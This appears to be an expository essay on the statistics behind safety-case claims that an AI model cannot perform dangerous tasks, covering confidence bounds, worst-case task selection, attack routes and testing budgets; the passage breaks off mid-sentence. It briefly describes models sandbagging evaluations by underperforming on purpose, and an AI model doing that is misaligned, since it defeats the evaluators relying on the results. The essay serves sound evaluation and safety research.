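# Bounding the Most Achievable Dangerous Task in Claims That an AI Model Lacks a Capability

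## Inability claims and what repeated failure shows about one task

Developers of AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs a power grid. When a model does badly on these tests, the developer may claim that it cannot do what a stated kind of serious harm would require, even with its safeguards removed. This is an inability claim. Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on each of 50 tasks, and 497 of the 500 runs fail, with all three successes on the same task. (This test suite is hypothetical, and the figures for it below are simple arithmetic.) These results support a considerably weaker claim than "the model cannot do these things", and how much weaker depends partly on the quality of the tests and partly on elementary statistics.

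An inability claim is usually part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The reasoning behind an inability claim, called an inability argument, is the simplest argument a safety case can contain. It doesn't depend on monitoring or on the model behaving well, because it holds that the model is too weak to cause the harm even if nobody restrains it. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments and later ones to stop relying on them, because developers can't make such an argument about a model that has the dangerous ability.

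Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into six premises:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified the strategies by which a user, or the model itself, could bring about the harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for those strategies: a model that cannot do the proxy task cannot carry out the strategy either.
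3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training aimed at them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay incapable throughout its deployment, although people may modify it and it may learn.
6. The red team is roughly as good at thinking up harmful strategies as the people and systems it stands in for.

One illustration concerns a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Counting failed runs can support only the premise that the model fails such tasks. It cannot make up for a poor choice of proxy.

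*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies this form of argument to cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and narrows that claim until test results can count as evidence for or against it. The first step is to specify risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, a person with technical training but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string from a target system, so a computer can score the result. To pass, the non-expert must stay below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice even with the model's help. Evaluators then choose a test setup, run the model and report the scores.

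Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their template are binary, so a claim with adequate support counts as true. They suggest attaching probabilities in future work. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe capability evaluations as a process in which evaluators turn the results on each task into a probability that the model can solve it, then combine those probabilities. They add that evaluators usually do this without explicit numbers. For a single task, however, a probability is not hard to estimate.

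### Success rates and the setup they belong to

A task is threat-relevant if a model that completed it would materially help to cause the harm in question. The suite contains K tasks, with n attempts per task, where an attempt is one run of the model. The success rate of task i, p_i, is the true probability that one attempt at it succeeds. The average success rate is the mean of p_1 to p_K, and the highest success rate, p_max, is the largest of them. The highest rate matters separately because a single task within reach may be enough for the harm. A task is within reach if its success rate is at least p0, a threshold that somebody has to choose. The true success rates are unknown, and so are their average and maximum. In the hypothetical suite, the observed average is 3 in 500, or 0.6%, and the highest observed rate is 3 in 10, but the true values may differ.

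A success rate depends on the model, its prompt, its tools, the time and computation allowed per attempt, and the scoring rule. For example, an attempt that finds the faulty line of code but never retrieves the flag can pass or fail depending on the scoring rule. Goemans and colleagues want different setups for different risk models because an attacker with technical skills can build the model into an automated agent, which may achieve more than the attacker could by conversing with the model.

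Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. It includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (software that lets the model plan and act over many steps) and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep revising all of these until they see no more spurious failures, such as those caused by a badly worded instruction, and further effort brings little improvement. Clymer and colleagues treat fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the gold standard, since a model that has trained on worked solutions and still fails probably lacks the ability. They note that the method can still mislead if the demonstrations are too few, the training does not converge, or the model could do the task by a method the demonstrations never show. Balesni and colleagues give an example of the last problem,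 in which a model that would have solved hard physics problems by writing a simulation may abandon that method after training on exact mathematical derivations.

A failure is not evidence of inability if the model refused the task or sandbagged (underperformed on purpose). Balesni and colleagues see three possible ways to address sandbagging: show that the model is incapable of it, monitor the model's reasoning for signs of it, or prevent it by training. They regard prevention as an open research problem.

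Every bound below therefore holds only for the setup used, and only if the model tried. Ten thousand attempts under a poor setup tightly bound the model's success rate under that setup, but not under a better one. Clymer and colleagues offer a partial remedy they call a margin of safety. If the model also fails much easier versions of the task, a modest gain from better scaffolding after release is less likely to make it dangerous.

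### The bound after n failures

Take one task that the model never solved. If its success rate is p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Ten straight failures are less informative than they look. At a true success rate of 10%, they would occur about 35% of the time, because 0.9^10 is 0.349. To get an upper bound, ask how large p could be before the observed run of failures becomes too improbable to accept. If "too improbable" means a probability below alpha, the largest acceptable p satisfies

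(1 − p)^n = alpha, and so p = 1 − alpha^(1/n).

With alpha at 5%, this is the 95% upper confidence bound. For large n it is close to −ln(alpha)/n, which is roughly 3/n because −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The exact bound first falls below 1% at 299 failed attempts. In the hypothetical suite, the model failed each of the 49 unsolved tasks ten times, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on any one of them is at most 25.9%, which is far too weak to show that the model cannot do the task.

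The derivation assumes that the n attempts are independent. Attempts that share a cause of failure count as fewer than n independent attempts. For example, ten failures during one server outage are closer to one observation than to ten.

Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three, and it became familiar through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by Louis. The 1983 article described a hypothetical new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old agent was known to cause them in 0.15% of patients, so 167 uneventful cases could not show that the new agent was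 as safe.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They therefore thought it premature, perhaps even irresponsible, to recommend a procedure based on a single study. A developer with ten failed attempts per task is in much the same position as a surgeon relying on the shortest series.

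### What the 95% refers to

The 95% attached to the bound of 25.9% describes the rule used to calculate it. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, define confidence as the percentage of repeated samples in which limits calculated by the rule enclose the true value. An evaluator who applied the rule to task after task would state a bound at or above the true success rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rates were. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p lies below 25.9%. The bound is also not an estimate of p, since ten failures are compatible with a success rate of zero and with one of 25%. A suite with few attempts per task yields high bounds because it provides little information, and those high bounds are no sign that the model is more capable.

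Assigning a probability to the claim that p is small requires a prior, a distribution describing what one believed about p before the test. Winkler and colleagues argue for using one, and their calculations show how much the choice of prior matters when there are no successes. With ten failures, priors that supposedly express no information give 95% limits anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%. In the contrast-agent example, they centre the prior on the old agent's risk and allow only a 5% chance that the new one is more than five times as risky, which lowers the limit from 1.8% to 0.11%.

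In an inability claim, an evaluator who already thinks the model is weak will get a low estimate of its success rate from very few attempts, but most of the reassurance then comes from the prior belief, which a sceptical reviewer would want the developer to justify. A prior can also raise the estimate, for instance when a slightly older model sometimes solved the task.

Winkler and colleagues also object that an upper bound meant to be cautious can have the opposite effect. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% in their full Bayesian analysis. The objection is a good one when a higher p leads to a more reassuring conclusion. It did here, because a higher false-positive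 rate made the disorder seem less likely. The objection has less force against an inability claim, because a higher success rate is always worse and an upper bound therefore errs in the safer direction.

### Tasks with some successes

The rule of three has nothing to offer once the model has solved a task even once, a limitation that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts among its key shortcomings. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson covers both cases. Suppose that x of the n attempts succeed. The upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer successes would have probability alpha:

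Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = alpha,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. When x is zero the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, and the earlier formula returns. A computer finds the answer as the 1 − alpha quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, a one-sided version of the formula in *Basic Statistical Methods*.

A single success in ten attempts raises the 95% upper bound on the success rate from 25.9% to 39.4%, and three successes raise it to 60.7%. Published tables often show larger values. Park and Leemis, for example, give 65.2% for three successes in ten because they use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. For ten failures in ten, the two-sided bound is 30.8% rather than 25.9%. An inability claim concerns only how high the success rate might be, so the one-sided bound is the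 natural choice. The evaluator must choose between the two before seeing the data, as StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* states, because an evaluator who switches according to the result can no longer claim 95% coverage.

Some regulators require exact confidence intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). These intervals are often wider than necessary. Successes come in whole numbers, so coverage cannot be exactly 95% for every true success rate p, and the method overshoots instead. The guarantee seems worth the extra width for a safety claim, though a developer needs somewhat more attempts to reach a given bound.

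The upper bound on the model's success rate is 60.7% for the task it solved three times and 25.9% for each of the other 49, although it succeeded in only 0.6% of its attempts overall.

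## Why the highest success rate matters more than the average, and when it does not

A developer with the results above would probably rather report the average of 0.6% than the 30% on the one task the model sometimes solved. The average would be a fair summary if tasks came to the model at random, but people who want to cause harm choose what to ask for. The argument for looking at the highest success rate instead is short:

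1. A person who wants to cause harm chooses which task to give the model.
2. One completed threat-relevant task is enough to help that person materially.
3. The person can find out which task the model does best.
4. The danger therefore depends on the highest success rate among the threat-relevant tasks, not on the average.

The same reasoning applies to a model that pursues a harmful goal of its own. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the objections change which tasks should count. (The success rates in the examples are hypothetical unless a source supplies them, and the calculations are simple arithmetic.)

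### Who chooses the task

Earthquakes and tornadoes strike at random, so an analyst can weight each possible outcome by how often it occurs. But attackers look into several options and pick the most promising one. For this reason, Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that conventional risk assessment suits natural disasters and engineered systems but not terrorism. According to Clymer and colleagues, arguments that a model is safe because of its restrictions conservatively assume that some users and some models will pursue the best strategy open to them. An inability argument needs the same assumption because it has to hold with the restrictions removed.

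Few attackers can choose freely among all the dangerous tasks. Schneier (1999) points out in *Attack Trees* that attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks, and that these traits determine which attacks a defender has to worry about. Bored graduate students, for example, seldom resort to bribery. These limits change which tasks the developer should consider, but for each kind of attacker the developer should still use the highest success rate among the tasks open to that attacker.

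Attackers may also avoid the best option on purpose. Brown and Cox imagine one who knows how the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. This attacker passes over the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, and carries out the one in the middle. Even so, the highest success rate limits what such an attacker can achieve. Let q_i be the probability that the attacker chooses task i. If the choice gives no further clue to how the attempt will turn out, one attempt succeeds with probability

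q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + … + q_K p_K.

This is a weighted average of the success rates, so it cannot exceed p_max whatever the weights are. It equals p_max if the attacker always picks the task with the highest success rate, and it equals the ordinary average if the attacker picks uniformly at random, with every q_i equal to 1/K. A developer who bounds p_max therefore doesn't have to predict how attackers choose, while relying on the average assumes that they choose no better than at random.

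### Which tasks count

If one completed task is enough to disprove an inability claim, then counting everyday tasks as threat-relevant would make every such claim false. For example, any chatbot can write a polite email, and fraudsters use polite emails. If such tasks counted, the highest success rate would be close to 100% for every model.

A task should count only if success adds to what the attacker could already do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and then estimate how much AI adds to it. Goemans and colleagues set a higher bar in their template, which is whether the model lifts an attacker to the level of a more skilled kind of attacker. By either standard, a task that a non-expert can already complete with a search engine does not belong in a suite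 about non-experts, however alarming it sounds. The comparison works less well for a model acting on its own because loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline, as Murray and colleagues note.

A model can help an attacker do more without giving them a new ability. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster or more numerous. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since superseded, and concluded that AI at the time mainly offered attackers speed and scale. Someone who could already write one fraudulent email gains no new skill from a model that writes a million, but may do far more damage. The highest success rate is a poor measure of throughput uplift, which also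 depends on the number of attempts.

The maximum is also very sensitive to mistakes in the suite. Suppose one task out of 50 is faulty because the flag is visible in the files the model receives. The fault can raise the average by at most two percentage points, but it can raise the highest success rate from zero to 100%. Reviewers can correct this with fairly little work by reading the records of the few successful attempts and removing a faulty task. They need a reason for removal that would have applied even if the model had failed the task. Otherwise a developer can make the highest success rate as low as it likes by discarding each task the model solves.

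### Whether attackers can find the task that works

Suppose the model's success rate is 60% on one of 50 tasks and zero on the rest. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and picks a task at random succeeds 1.2% of the time, which is the model's average success rate across the tasks. The average therefore seems to be the right measure for such an attacker.

The average is the right measure for that attacker's first attempt. Trying all 50 tasks once gives the attacker a 60% chance of finding the one that works, and going through the list twice raises the chance to 84%. From then on the attacker knows which task to choose and can tell others. A developer may even reveal which task works by publishing results for each one. Brown and Cox describe an uncertain attacker who attempts whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed.

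Searching is easy when attempts take few resources and the result is obvious, as when an exploit either opens a system or does not. It is much harder if each failure alerts the target or the attacker cannot tell failure from success. In those cases the third premise is weak, and the highest success rate overstates the danger. This error is on the side of caution, but it can still harm a developer who withholds a useful model because of it.

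Some attackers know more than which task has the highest success rate. In an example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and the attacker can learn beforehand whether B will work. The attacker carries out B if it will work and tries A otherwise, so the attacker succeeds 72% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), more often than with either attack alone. The defender in this example saves more lives by protecting against both attacks than by protecting only against B. A successful attack would kill a million people, and the defender's budget can save either 900,000 of them if the attack is B or 800,000 whichever attack it is. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the budget saves 576,000 (0.72 × 800,000).

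In an AI evaluation, a task's success rate is an average over the cases the task covers. Suppose a model breaks into 5% of servers because it always succeeds against one outdated program and never against newer ones. An attacker who can see which program a server runs will target only servers running the outdated one and succeed every time. Evaluators should therefore split a task wherever attackers could tell the easy cases from the hard ones. They will not always know where to split it, and Brown and Cox warn in a later reply that analysts' probabilities may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

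### How far the two measures can differ

The average and the highest success rate can be far apart, but not arbitrarily so. Every p_i is at most p_max, so the K rates add up to at most K × p_max, and dividing by K shows that the average cannot exceed p_max. No rate is negative, so the largest rate cannot exceed the sum of all of them, which is K times the average. Hence

average ≤ p_max ≤ K × average.

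p_max equals the average when the model's success rate is the same on every task. At the other extreme, it is K times the average when only one task has a nonzero rate, as in the suite with one task at 60% (50 × 1.2% = 60%). The observed rates in the suite with three successes follow the same pattern (50 × 0.6% = 30%).

A small enough average can support a claim about the highest success rate. To show from the average alone that no task in a suite of 50 has a success rate above 1%, a developer would have to show that the average is at most 0.02%.

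The difference remains even when the model never succeeds. Suppose it fails all 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. The earlier formula for n failures, with n equal to 1,000, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the average. That formula assumed a single success rate, but the bound still holds when rates differ across tasks. The probability that every attempt fails is the product of the terms (1 − p_i)^20, and for a given average this product is largest when all the rates are equal. Unequal rates therefore make an average above 0.3% even harder to reconcile with the results.

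The highest success rate may still be as high as 13.9%, or about one in seven, which is the bound after 20 failures at a single task. This is consistent with the bound on the average. If the model succeeded at one dangerous task 13.9% of the time and never at the others, its average success rate would be 0.28%, and it would still fail all 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time.

Another weakness of averages is that they depend on what else is in the suite. Adding 50 tasks that no model can do to a suite of 50 halves the average but doesn't change the highest success rate. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly, and that combined scores may misrepresent what it can do in the real world. Using the highest success rate removes the benefit of adding impossible tasks, but a developer can still leave out tasks the model can do.

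Success rates on different kinds of task can vary widely around the average. In the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 cybersecurity challenges, or 22%. Its success rate was 40% for operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% for malware development, but only 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone who wanted help avoiding detection would have learned little from the overall figure. The 40% is also an average over several challenges, so the observed success rate on at least one of them must have been 40% or more.

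### Harms that need several steps

Completing one task is often not enough to cause serious harm, which usually takes several steps. Schneier's attack trees are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it below, divided into alternatives and necessary steps. To open a safe, a burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, so the safe is insecure if any one of these is possible. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar must listen to a conversation and the owner must say the combination during it, so this method fails if either step is impossible.

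The cost of a set of alternatives is likewise the cost of the cheapest one, while the costs of necessary steps add up. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead. Similarly, making a model worse at its best route to a harm helps only until another route becomes its best.

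A route here means a complete set of steps that leads to the harm. The following table compares two routes with three steps each.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the steps | 30%, 20%, 0.5% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Highest rate of any step | 30% | 10% |
| Average rate of the steps | 16.8% | 10% |
| Rate of the whole route, if the steps are independent | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Upper limit on the whole route, without independence | 0.5% | 10% |

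Route A has the higher success rate both on its most achievable step and on average across its steps, yet the model is more than three times as likely to complete route B. A developer who applied the maximum to single steps would therefore worry about the wrong route. The right quantity is the highest success rate over complete routes. If the suite consists of separate steps, the developer has to combine them into routes before taking the maximum.

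Multiplying the step rates assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is often doubtful. For example, all three steps of route B might depend on whether the target is badly defended. The model might then complete all three against one target in ten and none against the rest, giving a success rate of 10%, a hundred times the product of the step rates. The last row of the table avoids this assumption. Completing a route requires completing every step, so the route's success rate cannot exceed that of its hardest step.

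This limit is valid only if the test of the hardest step gives the model at least as good a starting position as an attacker would have reached by then, and as many tries. The number of tries matters because an attacker who can save progress does not start again after each failure. On average, such an attacker needs about 208 tries at individual steps to finish route A and 30 to finish route B (the sum of 1/p over the steps). An attacker who had to start over after every failure would need about 3,300 and 1,000 runs. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can therefore make a harm look much less likely than it is.

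Dividing an attack into steps has other drawbacks. Murray and colleagues point out that it forces analysts to specify particular paths, so they miss some that an expert's overall judgement might have allowed for. Murray and colleagues also leave out steps that are useful but not necessary, because an attacker who fails at one can still cause the harm. A capability that is of little concern by itself may also become dangerous in combination with another, so a test suite that measures each separately could miss a route that needs both.

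### Bottleneck tasks

If every route to the harm contains a step that is out of reach, the harm is out of reach too, even if the model does everything else well. A developer therefore only needs to find one such step on each route and show that the model fails at it.

Rodriguez and colleagues look for something similar, which they call bottlenecks, or stages of an attack that pose significant hurdles. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then used records of past intrusions and a study with experts to identify the most demanding stages, and selected the 50 challenges to test the skills those stages require. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources needed for the attack.

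That analysis was meant to show defenders where AI might make attacks cheaper, so the cost of a stage was a sensible criterion. An inability argument needs a stricter one, because attackers can sometimes avoid an expensive stage. Schneier gives the example of PGP, a program that encrypts email. Breaking the encryption is extremely difficult, but someone who wants to read a message can instead record what the recipient types. A model's failure to break encryption is therefore weak evidence that it cannot help anyone read encrypted email.

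The blocking step must also be one that a human helper cannot do. If the attackers can do the 0.5% step of route A themselves, the model only has to complete the steps at 30% and 20%. Assuming these are independent, the route's success rate rises from 0.03% to 6%, which makes route A far more dangerous than route B, although the model is the same. Attackers may also buy a step, or leave it to ordinary software or another AI model. For each kind of attacker, a developer should treat every step the attacker can get done without the model as certain to succeed, and look for the hardest of the remaining steps. If no steps remain, the attacker doesn't need the model, and the danger is part of the baseline risk.

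Evaluators can save a great deal of testing by finding a bottleneck, a task that every route to a harm requires. An upper bound on the model's success rate at that task applies to every route, including those nobody has described in detail. For example, a model that cannot keep track of which computer it is controlling cannot, on its own, carry out any intrusion that moves through a series of computers. The evaluators can then use their attempts on one fairly easy task instead of dozens of harder ones, but they need a good argument that the task is unavoidable.

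This reasoning extends from necessary tasks to tasks that are merely easier only if failure at an easy task implies failure at every harder one. That holds if a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which Murray and colleagues assume to simplify their estimates. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot enable these is unlikely to raise high concern elsewhere.

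Gemini 2.0 Flash's results give reason to doubt that a model that fails easier tasks will also fail harder ones. It solved one of the 12 challenges graded hard, although it failed four of the eight graded easy and 24 of the 28 graded medium. The grades came partly from expert judgement, so the hard challenge may have been easier than the experts thought. Murray and colleagues define difficulty by how often a sample of models succeeds, which may give a more reliable order, but that order describes past models and might not fit the next one. It is safer to rely on failure at a necessary task, because a model that cannot do that task cannot complete the route, however the tasks rank in difficulty.

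### When many small chances add up

Some attackers try many tasks instead of concentrating on one. A criminal group might direct a model at 1,000 company networks and rob whichever ones it gets into. If each network is a separate task with a success rate of 0.1%, and the model tries each once, the chance that it fails on all of them is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 63%, although both the average and the highest success rate are 0.1%.

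| Suite | Average | Highest rate | Chance of at least one success, each task tried once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 tasks at 0%, one at 60% | 1.2% | 60% | 60% |
| 50 tasks at 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 45% |
| 1,000 tasks at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |

The first and last suites are about equally dangerous if an attacker tries everything, but the first is 600 times as dangerous as the last if the attacker has good information and only one attempt. A developer has to decide which of these attackers it is worried about before choosing between the highest success rate and the average.

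The 63% figure also assumes that the successes are independent. If they are not, the chance of at least one success can lie anywhere between the highest success rate and the sum of all the rates, which here is 0.1% to 100%. The low end offers little reassurance, because it requires the model to break into either all 1,000 networks or none. The expected number of successes is one in every case, because it is the number of tasks multiplied by the average success rate.

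The average is the right measure when tasks arrive at random and the developer wants to know how many successes to expect. For example, an AI agent doing office work may sometimes face a task in which it could delete valuable records by mistake. Nobody selects these tasks for their danger, so the expected number of accidents is the number of such tasks multiplied by the average accident rate. This estimate requires the tested tasks to be a fair sample of the work, which a suite of unusually hard challenges is not. Estimating the worst request among millions of ordinary ones is a separate problem that calls for forecasting.

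A bound on the highest success rate, p_max, is still useful when risks add up, as long as someone can also limit the number of attempts. The expected number of successes in N attempts is at most N × p_max, however the attempts are divided among the tasks. If p_max is at most 0.1%, the expected number of successes is at most one in a thousand attempts and at most a thousand in a million attempts. We cannot infer how many attempts there will be from the bound on p_max alone.

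*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates the expected damage per year from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. Across the nine models, all four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which rest largely on estimates by language models standing in for experts. But the structure of the calculation shows that an inability claim leaves out the number of attempts. If AI allows attackers to make ten times as many attempts, expected damage rises tenfold even though the probability of success per attempt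 has not changed.

Risks also add up across different harms. The template by Goemans and colleagues divides a claim about overall risk into claims about particular risks, and it assumes that risks that are acceptable individually remain acceptable together. They state this assumption openly and expect developers to rely on third parties to support it. The row of 1,000 tasks shows how the assumption could fail.

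### Weighing successes by their severity

Success rates don't measure how much harm a success causes, so the task with the highest rate may not be the one that matters most. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing a fraud that costs its victims $100,000, and a 0.5% chance of completing an attack that costs $1 billion. The expected damage per attempt is $40,000 for the fraud and $5 million for the attack. An attacker who wants any success will choose the fraud, while one who wants to do as much damage as possible will choose the attack.

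One remedy is to multiply each task's success rate by the damage it would cause and look for the largest product, or to add up the products when attackers attempt many tasks. But nobody knows the damage very precisely. Murray and colleagues found that when nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the cyberattack models, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The largest product may therefore depend mostly on a guess about damage, and a developer who wanted a reassuring answer could get one by choosing low figures.

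Varying the threshold seems better than adjusting the success rates, at least where estimates of damage are poor. Clymer and colleagues recommend accepting lower probabilities for graver harms, as in aviation, where regulators use a table with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. A developer could group its tasks by severity, find the highest success rate in each group and compare it with a threshold p0 for that group. A success rate of 40% might be tolerable for a minor fraud, while 0.5% could be far too high for an attack on a power grid.

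## How rare success must be for a task to count as out of reach

Severity is one reason to vary the threshold p0, and the number of times an actor can try is another. Ideally, a developer who says that a model cannot do a task would show a success rate of zero, but no number of failures can distinguish zero from a very small positive rate, so the threshold has to be above zero. A rate of 1% may be low enough if the actor has one chance, but an actor who can try 500 times at that rate has a 99% chance of succeeding. (The calculations are again simple arithmetic unless a source supplies them.)

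### From the number of tries to a threshold

Let m be the number of tries an actor can make. ("Tries" below are the actor's runs of the model, and "attempts" are the evaluator's.) As with the evaluator's attempts, m independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. If the model succeeds on 1% of tries, that chance is 9.6% with ten tries and 63% with 100.

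The developer also has to decide how large a chance of success it will tolerate. If that chance is r, the threshold is

p0 = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/m),

which is close to r/m when r is small. For r = 1%, the threshold is 1% for an actor with one try and about 0.01% for an actor with 100.

It matters whether m counts one actor's tries or everyone's. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed, so a chance that seems tolerable for one actor may be far too high for all of them together. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

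The formula also assumes that every try is independent and equally likely to succeed. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes methods that learn from earlier failures, such as repairing code after seeing how it went wrong. The formula understates the chances of an actor who learns this way. It overstates the chances of success if the tries share a cause of failure, for example when the model that can break into only one outdated program keeps trying a server that runs a newer one.

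A developer should not use the average success rate for the whole suite to estimate the actor's chances. For a single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this chance can shrink much more slowly when averaged over many problems. Suppose the success rate is 10% on one task and 0.01% on each of 49 others. After 100 tries per task, the average chance of at least one success on a task is only 3%, although the actor is almost certain to have completed the first task.

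### How many failures the evaluator needs

After n failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − alpha^(1/n). The task counts as out of reach if this bound is no higher than the threshold:

1 − alpha^(1/n) ≤ 1 − (1 − r)^(1/m).

Subtracting both sides from 1 and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ m ln(alpha) / ln(1 − r).

The number of failed attempts the evaluator needs is therefore proportional to the number of tries the actor can make. At 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 298 failed attempts for each actor try if r is 1%, and about 4.3 if r is 50%.

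| Tolerated chance r | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,981 | 29,808 | 298,073 |
| 10% | 29 | 285 | 2,844 | 28,434 |
| 50% | 5 | 44 | 433 | 4,322 |

These figures are for one task and assume that every attempt fails. An evaluator who makes only as many attempts as the actor has tries learns very little. In the hypothetical suite with ten attempts per task, ten failures are consistent with a chance of success as high as 45% for an actor with two tries, and 95% for an actor with ten. The standard pass@k estimate for the same data would be zero, as it is whenever the model has never succeeded. Reporting that zero without an upper bound would be badly misleading.

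Testing on this scale can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of 21,730 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, at about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that price, the 29,808 attempts needed to test for an actor with 100 tries would cost about $55,000, while the actor would pay $184. If both pay the same per run, the evaluator has to spend about $298 for every dollar in the actor's budget to show that the actor's chance of success is below 1%.

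Evaluators can sometimes measure a small success rate without waiting for a success. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigned to each successive word or word fragment. This method takes little compute, but it covers only one wording of the answer, so it would help little with a cyberattack that can succeed through thousands of different sequences of steps. Kazdan and colleagues use a few attempts per problem to estimate how success rates vary across a set of problems, and from that they predict performance over many attempts. They predict the average over the set, so their method doesn't bound the success rate on any one task.

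### Successes too rare to rule out by testing

If actors can try often enough, evaluators cannot afford to run enough test attempts to rule out that one of those tries will succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines this limit for tests that try to draw harmful output from a model. The mathematics, which Kaur describes as elementary, also applies to dangerous tasks, with a success in place of a harmful output.

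False certification of a single task means declaring it out of reach when it is within reach. Kaur calculates that requiring 299 prompts without a harmful output keeps the probability of this error below 5% if the true harm rate is 1%. That is a manageable number of prompts. (Kaur originally gave 298, which leaves the probability very slightly above 5%.) This is the same calculation as for one try and r = 1% in the table.

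For rarer harms, Kaur introduces the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses under a fixed testing budget. One hypothesis is that the risk is elevated, with harm rate p, and the other is that it is acceptable. In Kaur's main examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. A clean result, meaning n trials with no harmful output, multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

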